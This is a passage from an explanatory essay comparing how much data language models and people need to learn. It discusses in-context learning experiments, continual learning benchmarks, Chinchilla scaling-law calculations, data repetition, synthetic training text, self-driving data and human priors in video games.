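| Removing stray characters | 8 | 45 | 67 |
| Restoring words with rotated letters | 4 | 22 | 38 |
| Multiple-choice analogies | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| General-knowledge questions | 64 | 68 | 71 |
| Restoring words spelled backwards | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

Examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 most on the word puzzles. It could hardly do these from an instruction alone, and such odd strings seldom occur in ordinary text, so it probably learned the tasks from the prompt. The exception was restoring reversed words, which it could not do however many examples it was given. Examples helped little on general-knowledge questions, where the answers had to come from the model's parameters.

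Larger models got more out of the same examples. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while GPT-3, the largest, got all 2,000 test problems right. GPT-3 also got 80 percent of three-digit additions right, but only about 10 percent of five-digit ones. To check for memorisation, the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17. Some of GPT-3's mistakes came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

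Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training. Examples can also help just by making clear what the questioner wants. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 could surely finish a sentence without examples, but its score rose from 76 to 86 percent when it was given examples with a blank at the end, which showed that the answer was a single word.

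Newer tests use material that the model can't have been trained on, which makes recognition a less likely explanation. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write documents such as the laws of an invented country or the rules of a new game, then put each document in the prompt and set tasks that depended on it. The ten models they tested solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. With the documents removed, a model solved fewer than 1 percent, so nearly all the successes came from learning in context. Models did worst when they had to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment, solving about 12 percent of those tasks.

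The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, an answer counts only if it meets all of the experts' criteria, about 17 per task. A model that met each criterion 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 24 percent of tasks. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.1, and they probably do better.

Finding things in a long prompt is now easier for the best models than learning from it. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives mid-2026 scores on MRCR, a test of recalling particular items from long conversations. OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, scored 91.5 percent, but the budget model Luna scored 41.3 percent, though it was nearly as good as Sol at most other things.

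### Working out a line from two points

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 5), (2, 8) and (3, ?). If the pairs lie on a straight line, *y* rises by 3 each time *x* rises by 1, so the missing number is 11. A network can learn to solve such problems by training on a huge number of lines. Each prompt uses a different line, so remembering earlier answers doesn't help, but the same method works each time. Training therefore pushes the parameters towards a method that works for any line, including a new one.

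The practice also determines which answer the network will give when the examples fit more than one rule. The curve *y* = *x*² + 4 passes through the same two points and gives 13. A network that had practised on curves of that kind would answer 13, and neither network would be wrong, because both answers are consistent with the two pairs. As with the bags of marbles, the outer loop supplies a prior, which lets the inner loop learn from so little data.

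Garg, Tsipras and colleagues tried a harder version in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and a hidden rule multiplied each number by its own weight and added up the results. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors, from random parameters on 32 million of these rules. It never saw any text.

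A new rule has 20 unknown weights, so 20 examples are just enough to work it out exactly. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. This is nearly as good as least squares, the standard statistical method and the best possible one for this problem.

Memorising the training rules can't explain such a small error, because even the best match among all 32 million would give an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 rules. The best match among those would give an error of about 0.5, but the network did about as well as the first one.

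Similar training produced networks that could learn more complicated rules from examples. One could learn a new decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) from 100 examples, and it beat the standard algorithms for learning such trees. But each network was trained on only one family of rules, so these networks were much less flexible than a language model.

### How many tasks are enough?

A network trained on too few rules will treat a new rule as if it were one it has already seen. Suppose it has seen only the lines *y* = 3*x* + 2 and *y* = 10*x* − 5, and the prompt contains (1, 5), (2, 9) and (3, ?). The right answer is 13, because the new line is *y* = 4*x* + 1. But the network will answer something close to 11, because *y* = 3*x* + 2 fits the pairs much better than the other line it has seen.

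Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how much variety it takes to get past this stage. They used rules with eight weights, added random noise to the answers, and varied the number of rules in training while keeping the total amount of training the same. With up to about 64 rules, the network behaved almost exactly as if every new rule had to be one it had trained on. With more rules, it gradually improved on new rules, and with enough, it came close to the best possible method for rules of any kind.

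They found a threshold between about 16,000 and 33,000 rules. Extra practice on the same rules made the network better at new ones if it trained on more rules than that, but more specialized to the practiced rules if it trained on fewer. This fits Riopelle's finding that monkeys gained little from 2,000 trials on six fixed problems.

The exact threshold depends on the experiment. Garg's network succeeded with 10,000 rules in a different set-up, and a smaller network in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues needed only about 3,000. Larger networks needed more variety, perhaps because they have more room to memorise. The threshold also rose when the rules had more weights, and fell with a common training technique that keeps parameters small. These results don't show how many tasks a language model needs, but they make the claim about data more precise. A learner may need a great variety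 of experience before it can handle something new, and large amounts of repetitive data can't replace that variety.

Text doesn't come divided into tasks, so it isn't obvious why predicting it should teach a model to learn from its prompt. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the features of the training data that make this ability emerge. They showed a transformer series of handwritten characters from many alphabets, each followed by a numbered label, and trained it to label the last character. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could have succeeded by memorising the labels. They then tested it on new characters whose labels were assigned at random for each series, so it could get them right only by using the examples in the prompt.

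The network learned to use the prompt only when the characters came in bursts, with the same one appearing several times in a series, and when there were many different characters, each of them rare. It also helped if a character's label changed from one series to the next or if different people had written the copies of a character, both of which make memorising harder.

Ordinary text has all these features. A surname may appear ten times in one news story and then not again for a million words, and "bank" can mean different things in different stories. The story itself is usually the best basis for predicting the words that follow a rare name.

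Networks that were good at in-context learning tended to be poor at recalling the labels from training. Only a network trained on a few very common characters and many rare ones, in roughly the proportions in which words occur in natural languages, could do both.

The network's design also mattered. A transformer's attention layers give it direct access to every earlier item in the prompt, while a recurrent network must carry everything forward in its activity. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same data, and these never learned to use the prompt. The network that reproduced Harlow's result was recurrent, but DeepMind had trained it directly on learning new problems.

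### Training on data without facts

If text teaches a model to learn mainly because it is full of small puzzles, another source of puzzles should also work, even one that contains no facts. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cellular automata, which are grids of cells where each cell's state changes at every step according to a rule about its neighbours. The grids were 12 by 12, each cell had ten possible states, and each sequence of grids followed its own randomly generated rule. To predict the next grid, a network had to work out the rule from the earlier grids.

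The researchers first trained models on 164 million tokens of these grids and then on ordinary text. They measured the results by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In most comparisons with text-only training, the grids lowered perplexity by about 4 to 6 percent. With the grids, the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, needed about 61 billion tokens to reach the level it otherwise reached after 98 billion.

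Training first on grids helped more than training first on extra text. Lee and colleagues started another model on 1.6 billion tokens of web text, ten times the number of tokens in the grids, but the model that started with grids still ended up with 5 percent lower perplexity. They suggest that a network can predict text fairly well by learning which words tend to occur together, but can predict a grid sequence only by finding the rule behind it.

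To find out where the benefit was stored, they reset parts of the network to random values between the two stages. Resetting the attention layers did the most damage. Transformers also have layers that process each token separately, and for web text, resetting these worked better than keeping what the layers had learned from the grids. The grid training had also produced many more attention units that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the network copy the token that followed it. Other researchers have linked such units to in-context learning.

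So part of what a language model learns from text is a procedure that it can also learn from data with no factual content. The gains in reasoning were small, though. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. In some versions, the benefit of adding more grids peaked and then levelled off.

Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, tried something closer to Chomsky's idea of inborn grammar. They invented a language made up only of brackets and grammatical labels. Its sequences showed how phrases nest inside each other, how verbs agree with their subjects, and how a phrase can move to the front of a sentence, as "what" does in "What did she buy?". They trained a model with a billion parameters on this language for 500 steps and then on web text.

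The short first stage saved many more training steps than it took. The model needed 25,000 steps to reach a certain level of error without this stage, and about 29 percent fewer with it, including the first 500. Using random symbols or simple nested brackets in the first stage did not save any steps.

The model didn't end up with better grammar, however. It passed 75.5 percent of tests with pairs of sentences like those in the BabyLM Challenge, compared with 75.8 percent for a model trained only on text. A more complicated bracket language, with none of the grammar, also saved 29 percent of the steps. The invented grammar did give the model a bias towards normal word order. English was harder for it to learn backwards than forwards, while a model trained on the bracket language learned English about equally easily in both directions. Mita and colleagues had therefore built in a prior that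 resembles a human one in this respect, but the saving in training probably came from something more general.

These experiments support the idea that a learner can acquire strategy separately from content. They do much less to explain how children learn from so little language. Even the best result reduced the training text needed by less than 40%, while a leading model learns from at least tens of thousands of times as much language as a child.

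### Removing what a model has memorised

Researchers can also take a trained model and remove what it has memorised. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter language model in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They estimated how much small changes to different components of the model's parameters would affect its predictions, on average over about 20 million tokens. General skills are useful for many texts, so changing the components that support them has a large average effect. Changing a component that serves only one memorised passage has hardly any, because most texts don't use it. The researchers then removed the components with the smallest effects from three of the model's layers.

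Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of a set of passages from its training text. Afterwards it could recite 3 percent of them. Its scores on other tests, as a share of what they had been before, fell into a clear order:

- logical reasoning: 95 to 106 percent
- questions with the source text in the prompt: 93 to 99 percent
- factual questions answered from memory: 74 to 86 percent
- mathematics: 66 to 74 percent

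The model lost rare facts, such as who runs a particular company, much more often than common ones. In mathematics, the edit mostly damaged arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

This is good evidence that much of a model's reasoning doesn't depend on the components that hold its memorised text. But removing those components impaired arithmetic more than it impaired factual recall, even though arithmetic seems like a general procedure. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised components that few other tasks use. The method can't distinguish between these explanations, because it removes whatever the model seldom uses, whether that is a memorised sum or a specialised skill.

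The result gives some support to Karpathy's "cognitive core", a small model that would keep the problem-solving procedures and look up most facts. Such a model could use a calculator, so losing arithmetic might not matter much. But Merullo's model had already learned from trillions of tokens before anyone removed anything, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to reason so well without first learning the facts. The edited model was also no smaller than the original. The grids and the invented language are more relevant to whether a model could start without facts, but so far they have only shortened training on text.

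A core would also need to be very good at learning from its prompt, because it would have to understand whatever it looked up. CL-bench tests almost exactly this ability by giving models all the information they need and asking them to use it. The leading models of early 2026 failed most of its tasks, even with everything they had memorised.

### When the conversation ends

In-context learning doesn't change a model's parameters, so whatever the model learns during a conversation is lost at the end unless someone saves it. Harlow's monkeys, by contrast, could remember particular objects for months.

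The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but new training can destroy old skills. For example, a network might have a single parameter, *w*, and multiply every input by it. If the first task requires *w* = 2 and the second requires *w* = 5, training on the second erases what the network learned from the first. A large network usually has parameter settings that suit both tasks, but training on the second alone does nothing to favor those settings. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) dates the discovery of this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, to 1989. Researchers have since reduced it by mixing old examples into the new training, by discouraging changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, and by adding new parameters while leaving the old ones alone.

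Sutton and Javed think that a system must overcome this problem to be properly intelligent. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, they argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is so much more complicated than any learner or simulator that a learner's picture of it will always be approximate and need correcting. If they are right, no amount of training in advance will be enough, because nobody can know which details a particular learner will need. A new employee, for example, has to learn habits of colleagues and clients that no training text describes.

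Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. His research group's algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units so that a network doesn't lose the ability to learn. Published tests of it deal mainly with that loss, which is a different problem from forgetting. Sutton and his colleagues at their company, Oak Lab, are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that goes on learning and uses 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake". Lee's experiment doesn't really contradict them, because the model learned a general procedure from the grids and still had to learn about the world from text.

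Patel made a more practical version of the argument in 2025. After spending a lot of time trying to get language models to help with his podcast, he rated them about five out of ten at simple writing tasks. He complained that they didn't improve as he used them. A model might learn his preferences halfway through a session, but it would lose them by the next one. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and writing instructions for the next. He didn't think anyone would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became.

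Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that notes can do more than the comparison suggests. A prompt can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, and a model can look up far more than that when needed. Patel could save examples of his edits and include them in every prompt. A comment in the code may be enough to keep a coding model from undoing an improvement because it has forgotten the reason for it, as it is for human programmers. Companies can also retrain a model from time to time on what it has done. Mowshowitz admitted that continual learning was unsolved, but thought models could be enormously useful without it.

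Others in the same discussion expected gradual progress on the problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that people learn at work mainly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but that both gaps were matters of degree and were shrinking. He also thought other weaknesses held models back on most useful tasks. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined companies retraining their models every week and eventually every day. He gave a 50 percent chance that models would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel gave the same odds for 2032.

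Patel's saxophone example is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. Notes can convey a client's preferences or the reason for a design choice, but reading about balance doesn't teach a person to ride a bicycle. Much office work falls in between, so it is useful to test how much notes can convey.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 series of professional assignments, each with five levels. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools and save files. It must pass one level to reach the next, and later levels draw on what it could have learned from earlier ones. The model's parameters never change, so the agent can carry lessons forward only in saved notes, procedures and files. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7 percent of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 23.3 percent of the series. It had a second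 attempt with feedback whenever it failed. Second attempts with feedback raised the median system's score by 5.3 percentage points.

Those figures don't measure how much the agents learned, because a failure at the first level counts as a failure at all five. A system that never improved but passed 76 percent of the levels it reached would pass about 47 percent of all levels and finish 25 percent of the series, which is close to the actual results. An agent that learned from experience should pass a growing share of the levels it reaches, although harder assignments at the later levels could hide the improvement. Epoch AI's card game test avoids this problem by having a model play the same game ten times and keep notes.

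Elaborate systems for saving experience have not clearly beaten simply leaving the earlier work in the prompt. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* compared 12 systems on six series of related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, learning only from its prompt, came first with an average score of 0.196. The same model inside Claude Code came third with 0.185 and cost about a quarter more to run.

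## The Chinchilla formula: whether size and compute can replace data

People may need less data than language models partly because their brains are so much larger. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel estimates that the leading models have about five trillion parameters. GPT-3 learned more from the same examples than smaller models did, so a model the size of a brain might also need far less text. Nobody has trained one, but a formula from 2022 estimates how much data extra size could save.

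Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a company with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and summarised the results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

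*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. It has three parts:

- E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α, the size term, is the extra error from having only N parameters.
- B/D^β, the data term, is the extra error from training on only D tokens.

The exponents α and β determine how quickly the last two terms shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated them at 0.34 and 0.28, so doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about 21 percent, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by about 18 percent.

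"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had learned from. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, though both used the same computing power to train. Gopher had four times as many parameters but learned from less than a quarter as much text.

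### How much data an infinitely large model would save

Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D. With a fixed budget, 1 percent more parameters therefore means 1 percent fewer tokens. This shrinks the size term by α percent and enlarges the data term by β percent. At the best possible split, called the compute-optimal point, the two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

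So the size term is β/α times the data term, and the two together are 1 + β/α times the data term. If the model then becomes infinitely large, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is back where it started. The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so the number of tokens can fall by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. An infinitely large model would still need almost an eighth of the data.

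The original exponents were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the results by reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot in a published chart. They noticed that the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The DeepMind team later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the formula is consistent with 20 tokens per parameter, and the saving falls to a factor of about 7.

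Other fits give similar answers. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, assumed that the two exponents were equal and got 0.353, which also gives a factor of 7. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, let the size and data terms interact by adding them and raising the sum to a power. This doesn't change the compute-optimal condition, so the same expression gives the saving. With their exponents, the saving is a factor of between 2.6 and 8.6, depending on which training runs they used.

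If each synapse counts as one parameter, a brain is 20 times the size of a leading model. With the corrected exponents, the Chinchilla formula predicts that making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger cuts the data it needs by a factor of about 4. A synapse may be worth more than one parameter, since imitating a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers. But even an infinite number of parameters would only raise that factor to 7.

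Patel assumes that a person takes in 210 million words by age 18, which is about 280 million tokens. According to the Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model trained on that many tokens would predict text only as well as a compute-optimal model trained on seven times as many, or about 2 billion. That compute-optimal model would have about 80 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2.

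### Are people on a different curve?

Patel made this argument in a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Using the original constants, he estimated that making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs by about a factor of 10. He argued that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than language models, so they must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

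Patel added that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This is true of A, B and E, which don't appear in the expression for the saving. But the exponents matter a great deal. If both were 0.1 instead of about 0.35, infinite size would cut the data needed by a factor of 1,024. His conclusion therefore depends on the measured exponents staying roughly right for models and datasets very different from those in the experiments.

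The saving also depends on how much text the model was trained on for its size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies often train a small model on far more text than the compute-optimal amount because a small model is cheaper to run. Such a model has a large size term and a small data term in the formula, so extra size helps it more. Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or over 200 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 1/33 of the text. For a model at the high end of Patel's figures for today's leading models, with five trillion parameters and 300 trillion tokens, the saving would be a factor of about 16. Both savings are larger than Patel's factor of 10, but far smaller than the gap between a leading model's text and a person's, which is a factor of at least 48,000.

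A bigger problem is that applying the formula to a brain means extrapolating very far. Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens, while a brain has roughly 350,000 synapses for every token of language it takes in by age 18. Videau and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with hundreds of training runs and found that it is least accurate when size and data are badly out of proportion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions also get worse as the gap in computing power grows between the models used to fit it and the models it predicts.

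There is also more than one way to extend the curve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the usual fitting method. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget in each set. The predicted computing power needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146.

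These errors don't clearly support the view that size can replace data. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five models with the fewest tokens per parameter out of their main fit. All five had done unusually badly, with losses up to 70 percent higher than those of models that used similar computing power. With so little data for their size, these models resemble a brain slightly more than the others do, and their results suggest that ordinary training wastes extra size and that the formula overestimates how much it helps.

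The formula also predicts loss, which is a strange measure for comparing people with machines. By 2022 language models could already guess the next word of ordinary web text better than people, although some older experiments had put people's performance much higher. Judged by loss, an educated adult would look worse than a small language model. People are impressive because they can reason, hold a conversation or learn a trade after relatively little experience, and the formula doesn't predict any of these abilities. Patel compares the data a model needs to reach a certain loss with the data a person needs to acquire certain skills.

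Byrnes, who studies the brain, rejects the idea that a brain is like an enormous language model and learns quickly because of its size. He accepts that the idea is coherent, but he rejects it because the two work so differently. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life and plan using a model of the world, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

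Even if people are on a different curve, the reason could be inherited priors instead of learning to learn. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the exponents as changeable, and wrote that future work on models and training methods should try to increase them.

### Getting more out of the same text

Patel's calculation allows a model of any size but assumes that it trains on its text only once. Hoffmann's models trained on most of their text a single time. Chinchilla went through its web pages 1.24 times on average and Wikipedia, its smallest source, 3.4 times. D therefore measures both how much text there is and how much training the model gets. A model with little text but plenty of computing power can train on the same text again.

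Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training once on four times as much text. After that, each repetition helped less.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the decline more closely. On the second pass, a token was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as a new one. With 20 or fewer training tokens per parameter (counting repeats), the average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. When repeats are worth half on average, five passes over a text equal one pass over three times as much new text, and ten passes equal one pass over five and a half times as much.

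Making a model larger reduces the number of times it can usefully train on the same data. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters kept improving for about 15 passes, while one with two billion parameters began to get worse after about four. Larger models have more room to memorise the text, and further passes then stop helping them with new text.

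Byrnes doubts that repetition explains much of the difference between people and machines, because a person who goes over a memory has to stop paying attention to the world for a while, so replay takes the place of new experience. This is a fair point about time, but a brain can replay memories during sleep, and the networks that learned words from recordings of Coral's home needed about 25 exposures to each day's speech.

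Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words, which is what a child would hear by age 13 at Patel's rate. With ordinary training methods, both extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually made the models worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, which the Chinchilla formula rules out.

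The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training. A model can then afford a large parameter only if it keeps proving useful, which discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models were consistently better, and the loss followed a new curve, with N in billions of parameters:

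L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The exponent for size is 1.02, three times Chinchilla's, so each doubling of the parameters halves the size term instead of cutting it by a fifth. But that term was already small. At 1.4 billion parameters the curve gives a loss of 3.47, and an infinitely large model would lower it by only 0.04. This is better evidence for Patel's view of size than his own calculation, because it comes from models with as many as seven parameters per token and allows for repeated text. When this kind of model is trained on a child's worth of text, adding parameters stops helping much long before the model reaches the size of a brain.

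Kim and colleagues got further by training several models on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaging their predictions. Separately trained models tend to learn different patterns, so the group captures more than any one model. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. They estimated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would match ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text. They also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the group's advantage, so the finished model doesn't have to be large.

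The saving was larger when the model had already been trained. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text. By repeating data and using several models, they got better results from 4 billion tokens than the usual method got from 73 billion, and they put the improvement in data efficiency at 17.5 times. This is closer to an adult learning a new subject, and the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover it because it describes models that start from random parameters.

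*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a further gain from hiding random parts of the input during training. Still, none of these methods comes close to a person's sample efficiency. The savings from infinite size (a factor of 7), four passes through the text (4) and Kim's methods (5.17) overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied, but even their product would be only about 150. That is far short of 48,000, although the larger number compares the amount of language that models and people receive, not the amount they need.

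### Who wrote the training text?

Several newer methods try to save data by having a language model write more of it. Whether they save any overall depends on how much data that model needed.

The same Stanford group tried it in Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They started with the same 200 million tokens and had another model rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. Adding the rewritten versions to the training text was as good as having 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised this to 1.64. The best method split each document into pieces and inserted an explanation of how each piece led to the next, which raised it to 1.80.

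Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, did the writing. Meta had trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as the experiment was supposed to use. Some of what the small model learned could have come from Llama's training data instead of the original documents.

Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that this isn't the whole explanation. If the small model were only absorbing information from Llama, a stronger model should have gained less, but one five times larger gained more. In earlier work, Llama also improved at a factual task by training on its own paraphrases of the material. But Llama could write good paraphrases only because it had already been trained on so much text. The researchers used it because models as small as theirs can't reliably follow instructions, so a model trained on only 200 million tokens couldn't yet have done the rewriting itself.

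Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, mostly avoids this problem. It finds pairs of related documents in the training text, trains a model to write one document of a pair from the other, and then uses that model to write new documents. The writing model is trained on the same text as the final model, although a separate model helps to find the pairs. In tests with up to a trillion training tokens, the method gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much real text. If the scores improved in step with the data term in the corrected Chinchilla formula, 60 percent of the improvement would be worth about four times as much text, rather than twelve times, because the first extra text helps the most.

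The most dramatic claim comes from *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by the company Sapient Intelligence, which trained a model with a billion parameters on 40 billion different tokens for under $1,500. The model scored 84.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 60.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens, scored 77.7 and 58.0 percent. HRM-Text used 100 to 900 times less text, depending on which model it is compared with.

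Its design is partly inspired by the brain. One part of the network updates slowly and another updates several times for each slow step, so the model uses the same parameters several times before it produces a token. It also trains only on questions with answers. It can process the whole question at once and is trained to predict only the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested these changes separately, using the same computing power each time. An ordinary transformer that learned to predict both questions and answers scored 48 percent on GSM8K. Changing only how it handled questions and answers raised the score to 75 percent, and adding the new design raised it to 85 percent. Most of the improvement in this sequence came from the training method, though the new design alone raised the original score from 48 to 66 percent.

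This comparison is useful because every version learned from the same collection of text. The comparison with Llama is much less useful, because HRM-Text learned from tasks with answers instead of raw web pages. Larger models wrote much of this text, including rewritten Wikipedia articles, worked solutions to mathematics problems, and answers from reasoning models with the reasoning removed. Those larger models had learned from trillions of tokens, which the total of 40 billion doesn't include.

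The training text also resembled the tests. It included FLAN, a large collection of practice tasks that contains training questions for several of the benchmarks, such as the reading test DROP. HRM-Text scored 82 percent on DROP, while the other models in the comparison scored between 18 and 72. Wang and colleagues checked for leaked test questions and found that leaks probably made little difference. Practising on the same kind of question is still an advantage, though a legitimate one, and most of the other models may have had less of it.

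HRM-Text shows that a model can learn a lot from a small amount of well-chosen text. Students learn in a similar way, from textbooks that condense the work of many others. But even 40 billion tokens are over 140 times what a person hears and reads by age 18.

### Learning to drive

Driving is a harder case for replacing data with size, because a car can't carry a very large computer. A teenager learning to drive who practises for 20 hours at an average of 30 miles per hour covers only 600 miles. Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, over 300,000 times as far.

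Both numbers need adjusting. A 16-year-old comes to the lessons with about 93,000 waking hours of earlier experience. At the same average speed, Waymo's 200 million miles take about 6.7 million hours, or roughly 70 childhoods. That is much smaller than Patel's estimate of at least a thousandfold gap. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and Tesla's customers have supervised its system for about 10 billion miles of driving, equivalent to more than 3,500 childhoods.

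The companies also didn't need all those miles to reach a teenager's level. Waymo's cars drove most of their miles after they could drive, some of them to find rare dangers or to prove that the cars are safe. New drivers can pass a test after 20 hours of practice, but they crash far more often than experienced drivers, and a company can't put thousands of cars with that accident rate on the road.

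Small on-board networks may explain part of the remaining gap. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. That is about 1/3,000 of the number of synapses in a brain. If something like the Chinchilla formula applies to driving, a network this small needs huge amounts of data to make up for its size. But if data instead of size becomes infinite in the earlier derivation, the corrected exponents imply that a model less than about a seventh of the compute-optimal size can't match the compute-optimal model, however much data it gets.

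Byrnes doesn't accept this explanation. He challenges people to produce a general learning program that could learn to drive in 30 hours, and the challenge already allows for a childhood's worth of experience. He also rejects the reply that such a program exists in principle but would be too big for a car or too expensive to run.

The limit on size applies only to the network in the car. Waymo and Tesla already use large models in data centres to simulate traffic. They could train a much larger driving network there, test it in simulation, and then train a small network to imitate it, much as Kim and colleagues compressed eight language models into one. Nobody has shown a large network learning to drive from 20 or 30 hours of lessons, which is some evidence for Byrnes but not proof. A fair test would need a network closer to the size of a brain and something like a childhood's worth of experience,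 and nobody has tried that.

Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with one after millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. Hardware limits like those in a car can't explain this, because an arm bolted to a factory floor can be wired to a computer of any size. Robot controllers do have to react quickly, which favours small networks, but slower tasks such as folding laundry leave plenty of time for a large one.

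## Atari and ARC-AGI: learning unfamiliar games

Video games allow a cleaner comparison between people and machines than driving does. A researcher can give both the same game and count every action they take. The researcher can also change how the game looks without changing how it works, to find out how much a player knew before starting.

### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and angry pink monsters on the way. They recruited 120 people online for each version of the game and gave them no instructions beyond the controls. All the versions in this table had the same layout and the same shortest solution:

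| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures misled, with ice creams for spikes and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looked solid, and no two platforms looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid the locations of the objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
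| All these visual clues were missing | about 20 | 40 |

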